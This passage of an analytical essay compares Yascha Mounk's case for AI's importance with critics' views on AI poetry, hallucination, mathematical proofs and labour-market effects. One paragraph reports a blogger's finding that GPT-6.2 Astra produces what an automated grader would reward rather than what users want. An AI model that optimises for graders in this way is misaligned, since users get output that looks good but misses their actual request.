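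Another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. The researchers told a third of them that a chatbot had written the poems, told another third that humans had, and told the rest nothing. Every group read a mixture of both. The people who were told nothing rated ChatGPT's poems higher on average than the human poems. Those told that a chatbot had written the poems gave lower ratings than those told that humans had, regardless of who had written them.

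The experiment showed that people mark a poem down when they believe AI wrote it, which supports Mounk's view that some hostility to AI has little to do with quality. It did not test his claim that readers who knew where the poems came from preferred the human originals, because each group got one label for all its poems, and the label was often false.

He also wrongly places the study in *Nature*; it appeared in *Scientific Reports*, a less selective journal from the same publisher. Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) contains the same mistake, although Machery works at the university that publishes the magazine.

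Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Participants wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. The human poem they most often took for a machine's was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis accepts this explanation but rejects the study's title, which calls AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. He shows that a crude rule about rhyme and stanza length sorts the poems correctly about 88 percent of the time. ChatGPT wrote almost everything in rhyming four-line stanzas, even when imitating Whitman, who is famous for free verse. One of its Chaucer poems copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Davis expects that people would have scored very high if they had seen a few examples first.

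About 90 percent of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Mounk answers in a footnote that those with more experience of poetry were no better at spotting the AI poems. But the sample included too few regular readers to show much about experts, and recognizing an AI poem is a different skill from judging a poem's quality. Davis also recalls an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards described in 1929. Richards gave students poems without the poets' names, and they praised bombastic verse by Alfred Noyes and were cold toward a sonnet by John Donne, so blind ratings by casual readers were already an unreliable guide to great poetry.

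### What trained writers prefer

In a later experiment, reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. Then 28 expert readers, who had the same training as the human writers, and 516 college-educated general readers compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

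The trained readers strongly preferred the human passages. On writing quality, that works out to choosing the AI passage in little more than a quarter of comparisons. General readers leaned toward the AI passages, choosing them 50 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the model. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, while the trained readers agreed moderately well. Expertise therefore made a large difference, contrary to what Mounk suggests in his footnote. The results give the literary critics some support where ordinary chatbots of 2024 are concerned.

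The researchers next fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. This time the experts chose the AI passage 58 percent of the time for quality and 74 percent for faithfulness to the author's style. General readers preferred it by wider margins. The fine-tuned passages had fewer of the clichés that had put the experts off, and a leading AI detector flagged only 3 percent of them, down from 97 percent. The median cost was $81 per author.

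deBoer had written a few months earlier that he "absolutely 100%" disputed that AI poetry is any good. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested prose, so their result does not settle that. But it does count against the idea that nothing an LLM writes could satisfy a trained literary reader. It also suggests that much of the bland style people associate with ChatGPT comes from how companies train their chatbots, and that different training can remove it. The passages were short, though, and the instructions specified their content in detail. The human competitors were also imitating Han Kang and Rushdie, and may write better as themselves. Nobody learned from this experiment whether an LLM can write a good novel.

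### Rare errors and early cars

deBoer calls much of Mounk's case argument by assertion. That is a fair description of the list in Mounk's July essay, which runs through translation, chess, poetry, teaching, coding, illustration and medical diagnosis, and mentions studies only for diagnosis. Mounk's January list has a different problem. It includes chess and predicting how proteins fold, where the superhuman systems are specialized programs, not chatbots. But deBoer's replies are no better documented. His evidence on coding is that five minutes of searching will turn up hundreds of programmers complaining.

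DeBoer's more important objection is that chatbots are unreliable. They are usually right but sometimes make things up, and users can't tell when. For critical work, he argues, even rare errors of this kind are a problem. If a person has to check everything, much of the benefit disappears. In one trivial example, he misremembered the contestants on an old television show, and ChatGPT confidently went along with his mistake. A doctor making a quick decision could not risk the same kind of error.

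Mounk had already answered part of this in April 2025. He wrote that for decades cars often refused to start and broke down every few miles, yet today they run for tens of thousands of miles without trouble. He thought it far too early to assume that chatbots would never overcome hallucination. That is a good answer to anyone who says "never", but it doesn't make a chatbot fit for critical work today. The comparison also leaves out that a driver knows when a car has broken down, whereas an invented fact looks just like a true one.

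Recent measurements show how much the problem varies. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models hard factual questions and lets them say that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November 2026 rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. If a model got 60 of 100 questions right, that rate would mean it answered about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declined 16, so well under 59 percent of its answers would be false. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more of the questions right than Astra, but Astra often guesses when it doesn't know.

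Some other models guess much less. In the firm's October tests, the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often, so Argon is not necessarily the most useful. But the gap between 4 and 59 percent shows that frequent guessing is avoidable in LLMs.

deBoer also wrote that hallucinations were getting worse as models became more powerful. He had some basis for this in mid-2025, because OpenAI had reported that spring that its o3 model hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on one test. It has not held as a general rule. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article about Astra's predecessor, reports that independent testers found a significant drop in hallucinations. Mounk's hope of steady improvement has not come true either, as the 59 percent figure for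 a leading model in late 2026 shows.

deBoer's standard is too strict if any chance of sudden error rules a system out. Doctors and lawyers also make mistakes that nobody predicted, and hospitals and law firms cope by checking their work. The practical question is how much the checking costs. A programmer can run a piece of code to see whether it works, and a lawyer can look up every case that a chatbot cites. When a chatbot summarizes ten thousand documents and leaves out the one that matters, however, the lawyer can discover this only by reading them. His objection is strong for work of that kind. It is much weaker where checking is cheap, and mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check a proof.

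### From "stalled" to the Riemann hypothesis

In January 2025, Mounk denied that AI progress had stalled and said he expected companies to find new methods. They already had one of these methods, which DeepSeek had used to train its R1 model to reason step by step through trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. Mounk praised DeepSeek's efficiency but overlooked this method, which contributed a great deal to later progress. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had achieved gold-medal scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

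LLMs then began to solve research problems in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that an LLM first solved a fairly famous problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with a million-dollar prize for each. On a single day in October, the company posted 706 results by Williams's count. Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts and reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of them. The model made no progress on about nine in ten, but no human mathematician has ever produced several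 hundred such results at once.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, followed on November 20. The hypothesis states that, apart from the negative even numbers, the zeta function of a complex number equals zero only at inputs whose real part is one half. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers keep to their expected frequency. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

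Volunteers checked the proof within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities describe how in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement with the same name. Several independent programs then checked the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false one. Claude's tendency to hallucinate did not matter here because none of these checks relied on its claims.

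Even people who followed the subject closely did not expect this. In August, Anthropic had announced that Claude, asked to work on the hypothesis, had failed but had proved something related. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of forecasters with strong records had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That forecast may have been reasonable, since things with a 10 percent chance do happen. But Tao uses AI in his own research and can hardly be in denial about it. His guess supports Mounk's claim that people underestimate AI, but it counts against the idea that they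 do so mainly out of wounded pride.

Claude's share of the achievement is less clear. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the model, while the Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge. An expert also guided the work on Mounk's paper, which raised the same question. Mathematicians are checking a separate 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who used no AI, so a human may have reached the same result independently.

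Progress has also been less steady than the mathematics suggests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped a well-known test of graduate-level science from its overall index because the best models had nearly maxed it out (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Yet in the same week, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new flagship the same overall score as its predecessor. The next version gained five points in November. The research group Epoch AI, which combines different tests, did find an improvement in GPT-6 Astra. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record score in mathematics but scored below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Someone who judged progress by one release or one kind of task could easily conclude that it had stalled.

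The results of 2026 refute the viral posts Mounk complained about, which said that progress was over and that AI could only make shoddier copies of human work. They also refute some of what deBoer wrote. In a long footnote, he sketched a future in which chatbots stop improving, code assistants only edit what people write, and LLMs "cannot reason robustly". He called the sketch "chancy and unpredictable", so it was not a firm prediction. But he presented the weakness in reasoning as a fact about LLMs, and a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with that claim. The 17 million lines of Lean are also far more code than one person could write by hand.

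Other complaints still apply. Williams suggests that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Most of the abilities on Mounk's list, such as teaching and translation, have no equivalent of Lean for checking whether the work is good. Even in mathematics, a proof may not give people a useful explanation. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Claude had helped to prove the theorem but had not explained why it is true, and explanation is a large part of what scholars in the humanities do.

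The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects AI to become extremely powerful, finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves very hard problems but often misunderstands what the user wants. He adds that the model is good at producing what an automated grader would reward, which may not be what the user asked for, and that most user feedback has been negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded when the model came out that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

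## Whether AI will transform the economy

An AI model can prove a famous theorem without changing how a hospital or an insurance office works. In July 2025, Mounk acknowledged that AI had changed the economy little so far. He used the history of earlier technologies to explain why the large effects were still to come.

### Why Mounk expects a transformation

Some observers compare today's AI companies to the internet companies whose share prices collapsed in 2000. Mounk replies that the internet transformed the world economy anyway, and that the NASDAQ, an index full of technology shares, now stands four times higher than before the crash. His figure is right, but the index took 15 years to regain its peak, and after inflation it had little more than doubled by 2025. The comparison shows that a technology can matter a great deal even if its early investors lose their money, but it is not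 evidence against the narrower claim by some economists that AI companies are overpriced.

The internet also raised productivity less than Mounk suggests. Output per hour in the United States grew by almost 3 percent a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, about twice the earlier rate, and then slowed again. The economist Paul Krugman calls the end of that boom "disappointingly early". deBoer cites the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who argues that the washing machine changed the economy more than the internet did, largely because it freed women to take paid work.

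Mounk's main argument is that new technology raises productivity only once firms reorganize to use it. A small improvement developed within an industry usually fits the way its firms already work. AI comes from outside most industries and requires bigger changes, so its gains should take longer. The electrification of factories followed this pattern. In the late nineteenth century, many owners used one large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

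Mounk's main example is medicine. He says studies suggest that AI matches the most skilled doctors at tasks such as diagnosing a patient from vague symptoms, yet medical practice has barely changed. He blames strict regulation and doctors who don't want to be replaced. He writes that these forces can delay change for a surprisingly long time, but that it would be foolish to expect them to do so forever.

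The studies available at the time gave his claim about doctors mixed support. A 2025 review by Takita and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* pooled 83 studies and found AI about as accurate as doctors overall but significantly worse than expert doctors. Many of those studies tested older models. Brodeur and colleagues' *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* found that OpenAI's o1-preview diagnosed real emergency patients more accurately than two experienced physicians when all three worked from written records. Mounk's claim was therefore defensible for the best models and for diagnosis from written records.

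A chatbot that diagnoses correctly in tests may still not help a patient. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots working alone named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time, but people who consulted the same chatbots did so less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. Professional self-interest can't explain that gap, because no doctor was involved.

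Mounk also wrote that computer programmers had become more likely to be out of work than recent graduates in art history or philosophy. In early 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published unemployment rates of 6.1 percent for recent graduates in computer science, 3.0 percent in art history and 3.2 percent in philosophy. But these figures group people by degree, not occupation. They show a bad year for new programmers but are weak evidence about AI, because they come from 2023, when technology firms were cutting back after a hiring boom and AI coding tools were still weak. Computer science graduates who had jobs also earned far more, and art history graduates were much more likely to be in work that didn't require a degree.

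### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest case against Mounk's expectations. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades.

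They divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then learn to use the products, and organizations, laws and professional norms adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model that passes the bar exam may be too unreliable for a law firm, and even when a product is reliable, lawyers still have to learn to use it and firms have to change how they divide up and charge for work.

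This argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their position. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore not evidence against it.

They also object to counting access as adoption. A company can release a better model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12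 percent in 2024.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that AI's impact may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

In 2025, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to that exception, but they have since taken it more seriously. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs, but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization that will measure progress toward self-improvement.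 They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and say that adapting will take "dramatic institutional change", but they still think that people and organizations, more than the technology, will determine the pace of change.

### A dam or a lasting limit

Mounk and his two most careful opponents agree on a great deal, including that institutions slow a technology down. Narayanan also describes AI as a technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, the comparison Mounk called conservative. The Industrial Revolution supports the longer timetable. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and contributed most after 1850. Mounk's observer in early nineteenth-century Manchester would have been right about the scale of the change, but might not have lived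 to see it raise national productivity much.

Mounk thinks that as AI improves, the pressure to remove barriers to its use will grow, because keeping it out of medicine will mean giving up more. Narayanan and Kapoor think better AI mostly shifts the delay to another step. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials still take years. They also point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernizing it.

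deBoer offers nuclear power as another example. There was every reason, he writes, to think it would become the default source of energy, "except for those annoying human beings with their annoying demands". Nuclear plants still supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity. This is good evidence against the idea that useful technologies always break through. But a country has to approve, finance and build a nuclear plant over many years, whereas an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone.

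deBoer's favorite precedent is the Human Genome Project, which published its first draft in 2000. President Clinton said that it would revolutionize the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". Sequencing did become cheap, and it now helps doctors choose cancer drugs and track viruses, but most common diseases turned out to depend on many genes with small effects. The precedent is a fair warning against trusting experts' enthusiasm. It is less useful as a guide to AI, because the genome was a body of data that scientists still had to learn to interpret, while LLMs already do work that people pay for.

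deBoer uses such cases to accuse Mounk of treating a projection as a certainty. The charge fits where Mounk calls AI's importance obvious and urges readers to "grapple with the inevitable". It fits his remarks on employment less well, since Mounk calls the future of jobs "at best an open question". Judging AI by deBoer's own standard also means waiting, since he says the car visibly remade the United States within a quarter-century of becoming a mass product, and ChatGPT is only four years old.

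Mounk has since become more cautious about adoption. In the podcast episode *Kelly Born on All the Ways AI Is Changing Politics*, he mentions studies claiming that 95 percent of companies that try to build AI into their work don't end up using it much. He also describes a department store whose lawyers used to dismiss implausible complaints quickly. Customers now send polished letters written by chatbots, and the lawyers struggle to keep up. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that in competitive fields such as law, each side's gains from AI will cancel the other's, with little benefit to society.

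Current figures show that AI use is widespread but shallow. Fortune's *Goldman Crunches the Layoff Math* (December 2026) reported that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

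The profit figure supports Narayanan and Kapoor on timing, because it stayed flat over a year in which the models improved greatly. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect will eventually be. Firms often spend money on reorganizing before they benefit, and competition can force them to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. McKinsey's survey also came out before the strongest models of late 2026.

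### Whether replaced workers will find new work

Economists often reassure people that new technologies have always created new kinds of jobs. The Carnegie Endowment notes that 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that didn't exist in 1940. Mounk accepts this history but thinks it may stop being a guide to the future once machines, including robots, outdo most people at most tasks. He compares the economists to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth would always keep most people poor. Malthus was largely right about the past, but the pattern he described was about to end.

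The comparison shows that a long-standing pattern can break, but not that this one will. Still, like Mounk, The Economist's *The AI boom* grants that a technology able to do almost any task a typical person can might "break the historic mould".

The economists' best reply is comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from specializing even when someone else is better at everything. Suppose an hour of computing produces either 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans, while an hour of human work produces one of either. In the time it takes to write one lesson plan, the computer could write five contracts, while the person could write only one. So if computing is scarce, it makes sense for the computer to write contracts and the person to write lesson plans.

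The person would still have a job, but perhaps a badly paid one. No school would pay more for an hour of that work than for the three minutes of computing that could replace it. If computing becomes very cheap, wages could fall below what people need to live on. Something like this happened to horses, which could still pull carts after trucks arrived, but whose work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

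Narayanan doubts that machines will outdo people so completely. In slides for a talk at the World Bank, he argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where more computation gives a machine a decisive advantage, and that most future work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that when machines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains, and it isn't clear what they would turn to next. Supervising AI is also brain work, so whether people keep that work depends on whether AI eventually does it better than they do.

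Both sides cite radiology. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although he knows of no specific ability at which radiologists beat AI. Mounk finds the example hopeful because cheaper scans led hospitals to order more of them, but says it is "really unclear" whether this would still happen with a machine that matches people at all intellectual work. The example can't settle the disagreement, because law and liability protect radiologists, and their jobs would also last for a while if Mounk's dam analogy is right.

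Software is a better test because few regulations protect programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that AI speeds up writing code but not deciding what to build or delivering a working product. They also think companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. The payments company Block, for example, credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. In a survey they cite of over 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made them because of AI already in use.

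New York State asks employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI contributed. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may prefer not to tick the box. The notices also leave out people whom firms never hired, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring.

Evidence of slower hiring appeared a month after Mounk's essay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) studied payroll records of millions of American workers. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Among software developers of that age, it fell nearly 20 percent from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. This fits the observation in *Cognitive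 Debt and AI Vampires* (Srinivasa Desikan, 2026) that the software engineers who benefit from AI tend to be senior.

AI may not be the main cause of the decline, which began around the time ChatGPT came out, before firms could have reorganized around it, and while interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing jobs within the same firms and showing that the pattern holds outside the technology industry. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. In March 2026, economists at Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, but they did find tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Together,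 these studies suggest that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career but has not yet put large numbers of people out of work.

### What would favor each side

Mounk and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor all expect change to be slow for another year or two, so slow change in that period would not show who is right. A better test is whether adoption speeds up after AI improves sharply, as AI did in 2026. The sudden change Mounk predicts would be under way if regulators let AI do licensed work, firms built around AI took customers from older rivals, and American output per hour grew by more than 3 percent a year for several years. If firms keep adopting AI at about the same pace no matter how much it improves, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what sets the speed. The case for deBoer's doubts would be strongest if use leveled off even at firms that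 had had years to reorganize.

What happens to the young people who would once have become junior programmers will test the Malthus comparison. If most of them soon find other work at similar pay, the old pattern will have held. Mounk's fear will look much more realistic if they don't and hiring also dries up for experienced workers and in other occupations. Pay matters as much as the number of jobs, since wages can collapse while nearly everyone is still employed.
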